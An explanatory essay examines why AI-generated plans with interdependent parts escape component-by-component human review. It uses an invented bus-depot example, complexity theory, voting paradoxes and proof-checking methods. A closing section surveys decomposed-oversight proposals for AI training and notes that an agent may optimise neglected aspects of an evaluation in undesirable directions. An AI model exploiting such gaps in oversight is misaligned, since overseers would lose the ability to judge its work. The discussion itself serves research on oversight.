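# Why tightly coupled AI-generated plans resist component-by-component human review

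## What is a tightly coupled plan, and what does component review assume?

An AI-generated plan is a document in which an AI system sets out the steps it proposes to take. Such plans are now routine in software, where coding agents read and change code with little supervision. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents' "plan mode", in which the agent studies the task, often asks questions, writes out its steps, and starts work only once the user agrees. People also ask AI systems to plan budgets, research programmes and public works, and in each case someone has to approve or reject the plan.

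Reviewers often approve plans quickly. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they check agents' plans. Six described skimming, limiting their review time or approving plans with little scrutiny, and one would read a page at most before accepting. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result instead. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, but the behaviour is plausible because a long plan rarely shows which of its lines deserve attention. Changing the amount of detail does not obviously help. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that reviewers cannot catch an error in the low-level detail if they approve only a high-level plan, and may miss the action that matters if they have to look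 through hundreds.

Designers can respond by shortening the plan. The spreadsheet tool that Kumar and colleagues built at Microsoft limited plans to seven one-sentence steps. Designers can also divide the plan. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, two tools for coding with agents, prescribe a specification, then a plan or design, then a task list, and the developer reviews each document before the agent writes the next. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) counted 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, almost all of them begun in 2025 or later. Practitioners told them that agents behaved more reliably this way but that planning and review took more effort. Outside software, the division tends to follow expertise, so an electrical engineer might review the grid connection and a scheduler the timetable.

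Component review means approving a plan by approving each piece, without separately judging the whole. It works for many plans, but it fails when the pieces depend on one another in a way that no single reviewer can see.

### Components, interfaces and coupling

A component is any piece of a plan that somebody can hand to a reviewer separately. Whoever divides the plan chooses its components. An interface is anything that passes between components or that they share, such as a data format, a delivery date, a budget or a quantity of electric power.

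A dependency map is a table or graph showing which components rely on which. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many AI agents together, includes one in its definition of a plan: a set of steps, the dependencies between them, the constraints on each step, and rules for recovering or stopping when something goes wrong.

Coupling is the degree to which the right judgement of one component depends on what the others contain. A sample plan that Anthropic publishes for users of its coding agent provides a small example. The plan adds a panel to a website so that customers can check the status of their claims. Its three steps are to add a service that reports the status, build the panel on top of it, and link the panel into the site's menu. The underlying claims system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the panel must store recent answers instead of requesting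 them afresh each time. This requirement appears further down the plan, under "Risks", and a reviewer who received only the panel would have no reason to demand it.

An interaction fault appears only when two or more individually acceptable components are combined. Its interaction order is the smallest number of components a reviewer must examine together to see it. The order is two for the panel without its store of answers.

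A dependency map helps a reviewer find such faults, but it records only the links its maker knew about. One practitioner whom Felder and colleagues interviewed had received a plan that relied on a connection blocked by another team's network rules. The agent had overlooked the relevant rule, which was deep in that team's internal wiki. The links that a map does record can also be faulty. *GNNVerifier* (2026), a method for checking task plans written by language models, counts wrong or missing steps separately from faulty links and distinguishes two kinds of faulty link. In the first, the output of one step does not fit the input of the next. In the second, the formats fit but the transition goes against what the user asked for. An automatic comparison of formats catches only the first kind.

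### What component review takes for granted

Anyone who approves a plan component by component relies on two assumptions. The first is that faults lie inside individual components, where a reviewer can find them. The second is that if every component deserves approval, the whole plan does too.

*Task Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, states nearly the same conditions as goals. People divide hard tasks because they can keep track of only a few pieces of information at once. A good division should yield subtasks that people can complete independently and results that they can combine into a coherent answer, as when they summarise a book chapter by chapter. Several schemes for supervising AI systems start from the same idea. Component review assumes that the parts are already independent, while the textbook treats independence as something to achieve.

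The assumptions can fail separately. *RegHarness* (2026) describes a robot-control system that checks each step of a plan against that step's own goal. In one trial, the first plan did not locate an object called "tomato sauce", and the robot carried out all eight steps with a bottle, passing the check at each one. A final audit traced the failure to the choice of object, and the second plan used the can. The fault lay inside a component, as the first assumption holds, but the eight approvals did not establish that the whole plan was correct, because no step's check compared the bottle with the task.

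*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner of Bun, 2026) describes a much larger case. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Sumner had copies of Anthropic's Claude translate it into Rust, a change of more than a million lines. The copies worked through 1,448 files. Two further copies reviewed every line, instructed to find reasons it would not work, and a round of fixes followed. At that point, Sumner writes, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." Untangling circular dependencies between parts of the program then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors.

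That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers were AI systems, many of the errors may have been slips within a single file, and Sumner had always planned a long repair phase, which succeeded. But the file-by-file approvals were evidently a poor guide to whether the assembled program would run. Sumner also had a compiler to list the errors and a test suite with a million assertions, while most plans outside software have neither.

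### An invented example: the bus depot

The following plan is invented, and so are its numbers. A city asks an AI system to plan the conversion of a depot to 100 electric buses. The plan has four components, and each goes to a different reviewer:

- the buses, each with a 350 kWh battery;
- the chargers, one of 75 kW for each bus;
- the timetable, which fixes how long the buses stand in the depot at night;
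- a 5 MW grid connection, with software that spreads the charging evenly over the night.

A bus normally needs 250 kWh a night, and the charging window is 6.5 hours. The load on the connection is the number of buses times the energy each one needs, divided by the hours available, so 100 buses draw 100 × 250 / 6.5, or about 3,850 kW. In winter, heating raises the need to 325 kWh per bus, and a timetable with later evening buses cuts the window to 5 hours.

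| Case | Energy per bus per night | Charging window | Load | Within 5 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, normal window | 250 kWh | 6.5 hours | 3.85 MW | Yes |
| Winter use only | 325 kWh | 6.5 hours | 5.0 MW | Yes, just |
| Shorter window only | 250 kWh | 5 hours | 5.0 MW | Yes, just |
| Both | 325 kWh | 5 hours | 6.5 MW | No |

Each reviewer has good reason to approve. The winter need of 325 kWh fits into a 350 kWh battery. A 75 kW charger can deliver 375 kWh in 5 hours, more than the battery holds. The new timetable gives passengers better service. The connection has 30 per cent to spare over the normal load.

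Suppose the city also has every pair of components checked. The buses and connection pass because charging 325 kWh per bus over the usual 6.5 hours draws 5.0 MW. The timetable and connection pass because the usual 250 kWh per bus over 5 hours also draws 5.0 MW. The buses and chargers pass because 325 kWh takes about 4 hours and 20 minutes at full power. The chargers and timetable pass for the reason already given, and the buses and timetable pass because nothing in either rules out the other. The chargers and connection pass because software limits the power of the 100 chargers, which could otherwise draw 7.5 MW. All six pairs pass, but the plan still fails. The fault has an interaction order of three because it shows only when someone looks at the buses, the timetable and the connection together.

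The pair checks failed because reviewers followed the ordinary practice of assuming the usual value for any figure outside the pair. A reviewer checking the buses against the connection assumed the usual charging window, and a reviewer checking the timetable against the connection assumed the usual energy use. Each change raises the load by 30 per cent, and both approvals relied on the same 30 per cent of headroom.

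The buses would run short of charge on the second cold day. Five megawatts over 5 hours supplies 250 kWh to each bus. A bus that leaves full on the first morning returns with 25 kWh, so it leaves the next morning with 275 kWh but needs 325 kWh.

The connection allows 50 kW per bus, so the energy a bus may use, in kWh, is 50 times the number of hours in the window. That comes to 325 kWh at 6.5 hours and 250 kWh at 5. A reviewer therefore can't judge whether 325 kWh is acceptable without seeing the timetable, unless there is a written promise, which engineers would call a contract, that the winter window will never fall below 6.5 hours.

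### Simon's nearly decomposable systems

Some systems can be separated cleanly into parts, and Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) explains what that requires. Simon gives the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Walls with good but imperfect insulation divide it into rooms, and poorly insulated partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

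A table gives, for each pair of cubicles, the rate at which heat flows between them per degree of difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small amount ε. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

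Simon's table is in effect an early dependency map that also shows how strong each link is. It suggests dividing a plan where the links are weakest. The depot partly fits this approach, because the reviewer of the grid connection needs only the total load, not the route of each bus. But nobody can get that total from any single component.

However, Simon's result is only approximate, while a reviewer must either approve or reject. When the load is already 5.0 MW, even a very weak interaction can change the decision. Shared resources are also a problem. Simon argued that an economy is nearly decomposable but had to make an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most of the other sectors. In a plan, the budget, the deadline or the grid connection can have similarly strong links to most of the components.

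Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms. A plan that an AI system drafts in minutes may not have passed through any such forms, so his argument gives little reason to expect it to be nearly decomposable. Simon was not certain even about natural and social systems, and conceded that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely "escape our observation and our understanding". *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his account of social systems significantly incomplete by the standards of later complexity theory.

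Simon also noticed that an outline has room for the relations among its main headings and within each heading, but not for details that connect a sub-point under one heading with a sub-point under another. Those details tend to get lost. In a written plan, the link between winter heating under "Buses" and the last evening departure under "Timetable" is one such detail. A plan can look modular on the page because the outline format left out links like this.

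### Perrow's tight coupling is something else

The term "tight coupling" is probably best known from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began studying industrial accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow distinguishes interactive complexity from tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody designed and operators cannot readily foresee or understand. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies or staffing, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

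Systems can have either property without the other. In Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, a dam is tightly coupled but not complex. When part of it fails, everyone understands what is happening but nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher and retract a mistaken decision. Perrow worries about systems with both properties, where small failures interact unexpectedly and the results cascade.

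Perrow's coupling describes how failures spread through a running system, whereas coupling as defined above describes how judgements about the parts of a written plan depend on one another. The university, for example, absorbs mistakes well, but its plan for the term is heavily coupled because nobody can approve one course's room and hour without knowing what the other courses have taken. The depot's interactions are not complex in Perrow's sense, since everyone expects buses to draw power from the grid.

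The depot also contains no failure of the kind Perrow studied, because every battery, charger and cable does what its specification requires. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that Perrow concentrated on failures, but accidents can also happen when working components interact unsafely. They describe tight coupling as interdependence, meaning that a change to one part quickly affects many others. This definition is closer to the one needed for reviewing plans.

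Slack loosens coupling in both senses. Spare capacity slows the spread of failures in operation, as Perrow held, and also makes components easier to approve separately. With a 7 MW depot connection, for example, all four cases in the table pass. The timetable's reviewer can then ignore winter, because within these ranges it doesn't change any answer about the timetable. Modules have a similar appeal. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow credits Simon with the idea and notes that engineers can test independent modules instead of the whole system.

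Reviewing an interface requires looking at more than one component, even if the interface is listed as a component in its own right. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on the book, observes that an interface can count as a part of the system. On that view, talk of faults "between" components is only a manner of speaking, and a city could assign interfaces to reviewers like any other component. This is a fair point about words, and decent practical advice for faults of order two. But whoever reviews the depot's power interface must still consider the winter energy use, the charging window and the capacity of the connection together.

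### Long, difficult or coupled

Component review works well for a long plan whose parts are independent, though people often call a plan "too complex to review" when they mean only that it is long. A schedule for repainting 2,000 lamp posts runs to many pages, but reviewers can check each post separately because a mistake about one doesn't affect the others. Simon's comparable example is a thin gas, whose many molecules a physicist can treat as independent for many purposes. If length is the only difficulty, more reviewers or more hours will solve it.

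A component can be difficult to understand without depending on anything else in the plan. A new battery chemistry, for example, may be beyond all but a few specialists. Perrow makes a similar point about the production of drugs and fighter aircraft, which is "anything but simple" and yet linear. A better-qualified reviewer or a clearer explanation can resolve this kind of difficulty.

The depot plan fits on half a page and takes only one multiplication and one division to check. More or better reviewers would still have missed the problem if each saw only one or two components. Shortening the plan might have made the problem harder to find. The spreadsheet tool with the seven-sentence limit also instructs its agent to leave out low-level implementation details. This is a reasonable way to keep a plan readable, but a similar summary of the depot plan could easily have dropped both the 325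 kWh and the 5 hours.

A rough way to tell coupling from the other two is to check whether changing one component means reopening an approval already given to another. Painting a lamp post green instead of grey doesn't affect any other approval. Moving the last bus from 11 pm to half past midnight means reopening the approval of the grid connection, but only in winter.

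## When is checking every component enough to approve the whole?

Checking every component is enough if the plan succeeds whenever each component meets its own condition. For a plan with components x₁ to xₙ, the property reviewers want then has the form "C₁(x₁) and C₂(x₂) and … and Cₙ(xₙ)", where each condition involves only one component. The requirement for a lamp post repainting schedule has this form if all that matters is that each post gets the right paint. It no longer does if the total amount of paint is limited, because that condition involves all the posts together.

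Other properties can almost be checked one component at a time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask how a person can check a claim when a language model supplies arguments the person couldn't have produced. Their running example is an AI-written conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. They break that claim into a list of requirements: each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and two sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. Every requirement involves only one or two sessions, so an organiser who works through the list correctly can approve the schedule without considering it as a whole. This works because a schedule that meets every requirement on the list has no conflicts, by definition. An organiser who also wants related talks on the same day would have to add requirements for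 that.

### How the work grows with interaction order

Faults in the schedule have an interaction order of at most two, since looking at two sessions together is enough to see any of them. More generally, suppose the property is a conjunction of conditions that each mention at most t components. Examining every group of t components will then expose any fault, while examining only smaller groups may miss one. A plan with n components has n!/(t!(n − t)!) groups of t. For 20 components, at five minutes a group, the work looks like this:

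| Group size | Number of groups | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | under 2 hours |
| 2 | 190 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 1,140 | 95 hours |
| 4 | 4,845 | 404 hours |
| 6 | 38,760 | 3,230 hours |

The last row amounts to nearly two years of one person's working time, and five minutes is an optimistic estimate for comparing six components. Dividing the plan more finely makes each piece easier to read but creates many more groups to check. A plan with 40 components has 780 pairs and more than 3.8 million groups of six.

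These counts assume that the reviewer doesn't know where the faults might be. Twenty components that cost €1.05 million each will overrun a budget of €20 million, although any 19 of them cost only €19.95 million. That fault has an interaction order of 20, the highest possible, but anyone who adds up the costs will find it. High order is therefore not a problem if reviewers know what the components share. The faults that take many checks to find are those nobody thought to look for, like the overload at the bus depot. A complete dependency map would narrow the search to linked groups, and software testers use designs called covering arrays to try many combinations in few runs.

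### Why a correct change can make the plan worse

Reviewers also correct the errors they find, and in a coupled plan even an accurate correction to one component can make the whole plan worse. In a hypothetical hospital plan, one component forecasts 120 patients a day and another assumes that each ward can treat 12, so the plan provides ten wards. Both figures are 20 per cent too high, but ten wards is the right number because 100 patients will come each day and each ward can treat 10. If the reviewer of the forecast corrects 120 to 100, the plan divides 100 by 12 and rounds up to nine wards, which can treat only 90 of the 100 patients.

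Correcting the other figure too would bring the plan back to ten wards. But if a national planning rule fixes that figure at 12 patients per ward, the incorrect forecast of 120 patients is the one that gives the hospital the ten wards it needs.

Economists call this the problem of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the general theory in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 1956. An efficient economy satisfies certain conditions, such as prices equal to marginal costs. If something prevents one condition from holding, satisfying all the others is generally no longer the best available policy. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when an economy violates two or more of the conditions, removing one violation is not guaranteed to help, and adding another may even be an improvement. The usual example is a polluting monopoly, whose high prices hold down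 output and therefore pollution.

The mathematics of second-best theory does not depend on markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the model from its economic interpretation and applies it to the choice of normative principles. The quantities in a coupled plan seem to fit the model more easily than those principles do. However, the theorem establishes only that a partial correction can backfire, not how often it does. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes", and *Second-Best Theory* recounts that much of the early work after 1956 investigated whether piecemeal policies could still be optimal. A reviewer who finds a wrong forecast should still correct it, but must then reopen the approval of everything that used the old figure.

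The NK model shows how improving one choice at a time gets stuck at a local optimum, an arrangement that no single change improves. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed the model in the late 1980s to study evolution. It has N genes, which could equally be N yes-or-no choices in a plan. Each choice contributes a random amount to the total score, and that amount depends on the choice itself and on K others.

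If K is 0, the choices don't interact, so there is only one local optimum. *Models of Extinction* explains that single improving changes lead to it from any starting point. If K is N − 1, every choice interacts with every other, and changing one of them redraws all the contributions at random. Each arrangement has N neighbours, one for each choice that could be flipped. It is a local optimum if it scores higher than all of them, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1) because all N + 1 scores are random. There are 2^N arrangements, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1), the figure that *Local Optima Networks* (2014) gives. That is about 93 for 10 choices and nearly 50,000 for 20.

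Only one of the 93 arrangements is the best. Reviewers who accept every single-component change that helps and reject the rest will end up at one of the 93. From there, changing any one component makes the plan worse, even if changing three together would make it much better.

Interactions between choices cause fewer problems when they stay within blocks. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) analyses a version of the model in which choices interact only within their own block. An arrangement is then a local optimum exactly when every block is at a local optimum. Ten choices in two blocks of five have about 28 local optima on average, compared with 93 in the fully random landscape. A planner can find the best arrangement by trying the 32 possibilities in each block, 64 in total, rather than all 1,024. Component review works here if each component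 is a whole block, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. The fully random landscape is an extreme case, and 93 is not an estimate for any actual plan, because real plans have structure and competent planners can foresee many effects of a change.

### When several reviewers vote on each component

Component approvals can be misleading even when the components don't interact. Suppose a panel of three agrees that a plan is acceptable if and only if both of its components are.

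| | Component A | Component B | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three reviewers can pass every component of a plan by two votes to one even though only one of them accepts the whole plan. This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant breached it. In the paper's second example, employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. All three premises win majorities, although every employee rejects the conclusion. This happens because a different majority supports each premise.

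List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can entirely remove the problem while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for every possible combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all people alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. For some combinations of individual judgements, any such rule produces group judgements that are incomplete, inconsistent, or missing something they imply.

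A group must therefore give something up. Component review gives up the equal treatment of propositions, because the group votes only on the components and derives the verdict on the plan from those results. List and Pettit consider this workable where people agree on which questions come first. Alternatively, a group can require larger majorities. For k propositions, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the voters guarantees consistency. Two components and the plan make three propositions, so a panel of three would have to be unanimous and would often reach no decision.

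In this dilemma, two of the three reviewers expect the plan to fail, but the tallies for A and B don't show this. Reviewers would have to be asked one more question to find out. The plan may still be good, since Reviewers 1 and 2 may each be wrong about the component they rejected.

### Some properties of the whole do yield to local checks

A verifier can sometimes judge a heavily coupled whole without examining all of it. For some properties that depend on every part at once, the verifier can make a few small checks and be almost certain of the answer, provided somebody first rewrites the claim in a suitable form.

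The best-known method is the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. An untrusted prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1, and a verifier checks the claim without computing the sum. For example, the polynomial g(x, y) = x + 2xy has the values g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 1 and g(1,1) = 3, so the sum is 4. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime, here 101, and the verifier picks random numbers from 0 to 100.

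| Step | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 4 | 6 |
| Prover sends a line that should equal g(x,0) + g(x,1) | 4x | 6x |
| Verifier adds the line's values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4, passes | 0 + 6 = 6, passes |
| Verifier picks x = 5 at random | 20 | 30 |
| Prover sends a line that should equal g(5, y) | 5 + 10y | 10 + 10y |
| Verifier adds the line's values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20, passes | 10 + 20 = 30, passes |
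| Verifier picks y = 7 at random | 75 | 80 |
| Verifier computes g(5, 7) = 75 | Accepts | Rejects |

To support a false sum, the cheating prover must send a wrong line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong line matches the correct one at the random x with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise the prover must defend a new false claim, about g(5,0) + g(5,1), and again escapes with probability at most 1/101. The total chance of escaping is at most 2/101, and the verifier can make it as small as it likes by using a larger prime. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) proves the general bound by the same reasoning.

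The verifier must also check that each message is a straight line, or in general a polynomial of low degree, so that a prover can't confine an error to one point. Without this check, a prover could send a complicated curve that has a false value at x = 1 and the correct value at all 100 other points, and the verifier would catch the error only if it happened to pick 1. *The Sum-Check Protocol* describes this attack, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) identifies the degree check as a requirement of the security proof.

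With two variables, the verifier could just as easily add up the four values directly. With 30 variables there are over a billion values, but the verifier needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of g. A 2020 tutorial from ZKProof, a group that works on standards for cryptographic proofs, applies the method to counting triangles in a network, which are sets of three nodes all linked to one another. Recognising a triangle requires looking at three nodes together, and 20 nodes form 1,140 sets of three, just as 20 components do. But once the table of links is encoded as a polynomial, the verifier's work grows only with the size of the table, roughly n² for n nodes, while the prover's work is of order n³. The large counts for groups of components therefore arise from inspecting each group directly, which a good encoding can avoid.

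Sum-check requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem shows that the prover can instead write everything down beforehand, and the verifier need read only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, introduce it as a solution for journal editors who receive long and often wrong proofs of famous conjectures. The theorem covers every claim that has a reasonably short proof a computer can check efficiently. Such a proof can be rewritten in a special format that is at most polynomially longer than the original. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim in this format, and accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with a probability of at most one half. Ten independent checks reduce that probability to less than one in a thousand. An early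 version of the verifier read about a million bits, and Johan Håstad later reduced the number to essentially three.

Moshkovitz explains in *The Tale of the PCP Theorem* why reading a small part of a probabilistically checkable proof can be enough. An ordinary proof is a chain of statements in which one bad step can ruin the conclusion, so a reader has to follow every step. In a probabilistically checkable proof, many different statements each imply the same conclusion. If the conclusion is false, almost all of the implications fail, so checking one at random is very likely to reveal that it is false.

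Random checks do much worse on a plan in its original form. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if one of a conference schedule's J requirements fails, a randomly chosen check has only a 1/J chance of catching it. In their example, a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser performs each check correctly 90 per cent of the time. The organiser needs more than 300 passed checks, three times the number of requirements, to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule at 5 per cent.

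The length of the special format is also no longer much of an obstacle. Gay and Jeronimo (2026), in *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n)*, reduced it to the order of n log n bits for a computation with n gates and wires. It is still not known whether the length can grow only in proportion to n.

### What people still have to read in a machine-checked proof

Machine-checked proofs rely on local checking. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author writes a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic. Each check is local because a step must name everything it relies on. If every step passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, however long or interdependent the proof is.

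People must still read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists ways these can go wrong. The code may define a term differently from what the author meant, the author may have left out an assumption, or nothing may satisfy all the conditions at once, which makes the theorem true only because it applies to nothing. The last is an interaction fault, since each condition can look sensible alone. In one kinetic theory formalisation, human reviewers caught a statement that held only trivially.

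*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines a large release of AI-generated Lean proofs and finds that people need to read only 0.263 per cent of it. That part is not easy to read. It contains 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written specially for them, including a new definition of the complexity class NP, and a reader has to compare each definition with its standard meaning. According to the laboratory's records, no human expert in the field had done so.

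Errors in such statements are common. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed the results by hand. AI systems then audited the files and found mistakes in 11 translations. They also found seven published theorems that were false as written because their papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, another collection, has accepted 511 corrections of this kind for 3,604 statements.

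Counts of successful checks can mislead here too. *ProofVMM* (2026), a method for auditing Lean projects, looks for problems that a count of "proved" results does not show, such as lemmas that do not lead to the main theorem and results that are narrower than advertised. Other tools can list the axioms behind a theorem and find unfinished steps, as *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the right mathematics.

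### Why most plans lack such an encoding

These methods can help check parts of a plan. If a plan depends on a large matrix calculation, a reviewer can test the product AB = C by choosing a random column of zeros and ones, multiplying it by B and then by A, and comparing the result with C times the column. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues put the risk of accepting a wrong product at no more than 3.3 per cent with five such tests and 6.2 per cent with multiplication by hand. Those figures assume a level of human reliability in calculation that nobody has yet measured.

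A whole plan is harder to verify because the verifier needs something fixed to check against. The verifier can compute g(5, 7) at the end of sum-check only because it has g, but nobody has a formula for how a plan will turn out. A plan's results depend on weather, suppliers and rules that may be missing from the file, like the network rules that blocked one software agent's plan. A formal proof can show that a budget follows from its prices, but not that the prices are right.

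Goals are also often too vague to encode. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements, creative work and questions of preference from their guarantees because these lack a usable test of truth. The goal that a transport plan should "serve passengers well" has the same problem. Debate protocols, in which AI systems argue before a judge, are meant to extend the theory to claims that need human judgement. Even for precise questions, finding the right polynomial can take what the ZKProof tutorial calls "a good deal of cleverness". A method for counting triangles doesn't transfer to checking a construction schedule.

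An encoding also covers only the conditions that somebody has put into it. For the bus depot, somebody would have to write that the charging load must stay within the grid connection's limit in every season. A reviewer could then find the fault with ordinary arithmetic, without a polynomial.

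## Do safe components make a safe whole?

People who train AI systems face a harder version of the plan reviewer's problem, because someone or something has to score the system's attempts. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can reliably score a design for a city's transit system, and its effects could take ten years to appear. Decomposed oversight is a proposed solution that splits the hard judgement into easier ones, has people or weaker AI systems make those, and combines the answers. Two proposals from 2018 describe how to do this, and researchers have argued ever since about whether good judgements of the pieces produce a good judgement of the whole.

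### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training loop between a human expert and an AI model. The expert receives a question, asks a copy of the model a helpful subquestion, and gets an answer. After several such rounds, the expert answers the original question. The model then learns to predict, from the question alone, the answer that the expert and the copies reached together. The loop then repeats with the improved model.

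At first the model answers at random, so the expert effectively works alone. The model learns to copy the expert's answers to easy questions, and the expert can then use those answers to solve slightly harder ones. If all goes well, the final model approximates a huge team of copies of the expert. A second model learns to imitate how the expert chooses subquestions and combines answers, so the expert doesn't have to take part every time.

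In one test task, a rule sends each of 64 items to some item in the same set, and the question is where an item ends up after a given number of applications. For eight applications, the expert asks which item it reaches after four, then where that item goes after four more. Once the model has learned to answer for eight, the expert and the model together can answer for sixteen. The second subquestion depends on the first answer, but that answer is only a single item.

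On five tasks of this kind, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that divides the questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the expert's place, so the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

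Their example of a real task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. The expert asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the model split these into narrower questions about, for example, capacity on key routes, likely delays and the cost of comparable projects. The expert then weighs the answers, which requires value judgements as well as facts.

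This goes beyond component review because the expert can ask about combinations. An expert examining the bus depot could ask what the load would be if winter energy use and the shorter charging window coincided. But the expert has to think of that question without help from the procedure. An expert who asks only about each component, or about each pair at the usual values, will get true answers and approve the depot.

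Christiano and colleagues' method makes the modest assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. A 10 per cent improvement would do, since the model can learn from it and the next round can add more. That may be enough for training to make progress, but it is a weak basis for approving a particular plan, because a team can outperform its members on average and still miss most faults that involve three components.

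### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) applies a similar idea to judging results. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to earn high predicted scores. This works only if the user can tell good outcomes from bad. For harder tasks, the user first trains an assistant in the same way on a narrower task, and the assistant then helps the user judge the next agent. Repeating this is supposed to let the user train agents on tasks that no unaided person could evaluate.

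Suppose the agent's task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace the characters' development and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the method relies on that. It also assumes that a model can learn what the user wants.

The assistants can all do their jobs well and still miss an interaction fault. For example, a character's three-day journey in chapter 3 may make it impossible for her to be at the battle in chapter 4. A good plot summary could leave out the length of the journey, and the other assistants would have no reason to mention it.

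Leike and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They say the user must cover every aspect when dividing up the evaluation, because an agent may optimise any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. One agent could propose the division and another look for omissions. But a list of aspects can cover every sentence of a novel and still leave out how the chapters fit together.

Leike and colleagues also leave open whether errors accumulate from one generation of agents to the next. If each generation had a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious misjudgement that nobody later corrected, a chain of ten would go wrong about 18 per cent of the time. They hope that training can dampen small mistakes, for example by having several agents check one another. If it can, alignment could be proved by induction, starting with a first agent that is aligned, meaning that it does what its user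 intends, and showing that each aligned agent helps to produce another.

### Factored cognition and Ought's experiments

Both proposals assume that hard thinking can be divided into easier pieces. Ought, a research organisation that tested the idea on people, describes these pieces in *Factored Cognition* as "many small and mostly independent tasks". In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans state the factored cognition hypothesis more strictly, saying that people should be able to solve complex problems by repeatedly dividing them into self-contained tasks, each of which someone could complete without knowing anything about the larger problem. Someone working on part of a hard physics problem needn't even know that the subject is physics.

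From September to November 2018, 103 programmers worked in ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems. Each player saw only the notes and code that earlier players had left. They started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans caution against a direct comparison because they ran no controlled test, the players had no practice at dividing problems, and their work was spread thinly over many problems.

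One participant made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step. Writing a fast test for prime numbers, for instance, took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the whole problem. Finding a bug was harder, because it often meant understanding both the problem and the code. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line remained after 41 people had worked on the problem. All of them could see the line, but ten minutes was too short to work out what it should have been.

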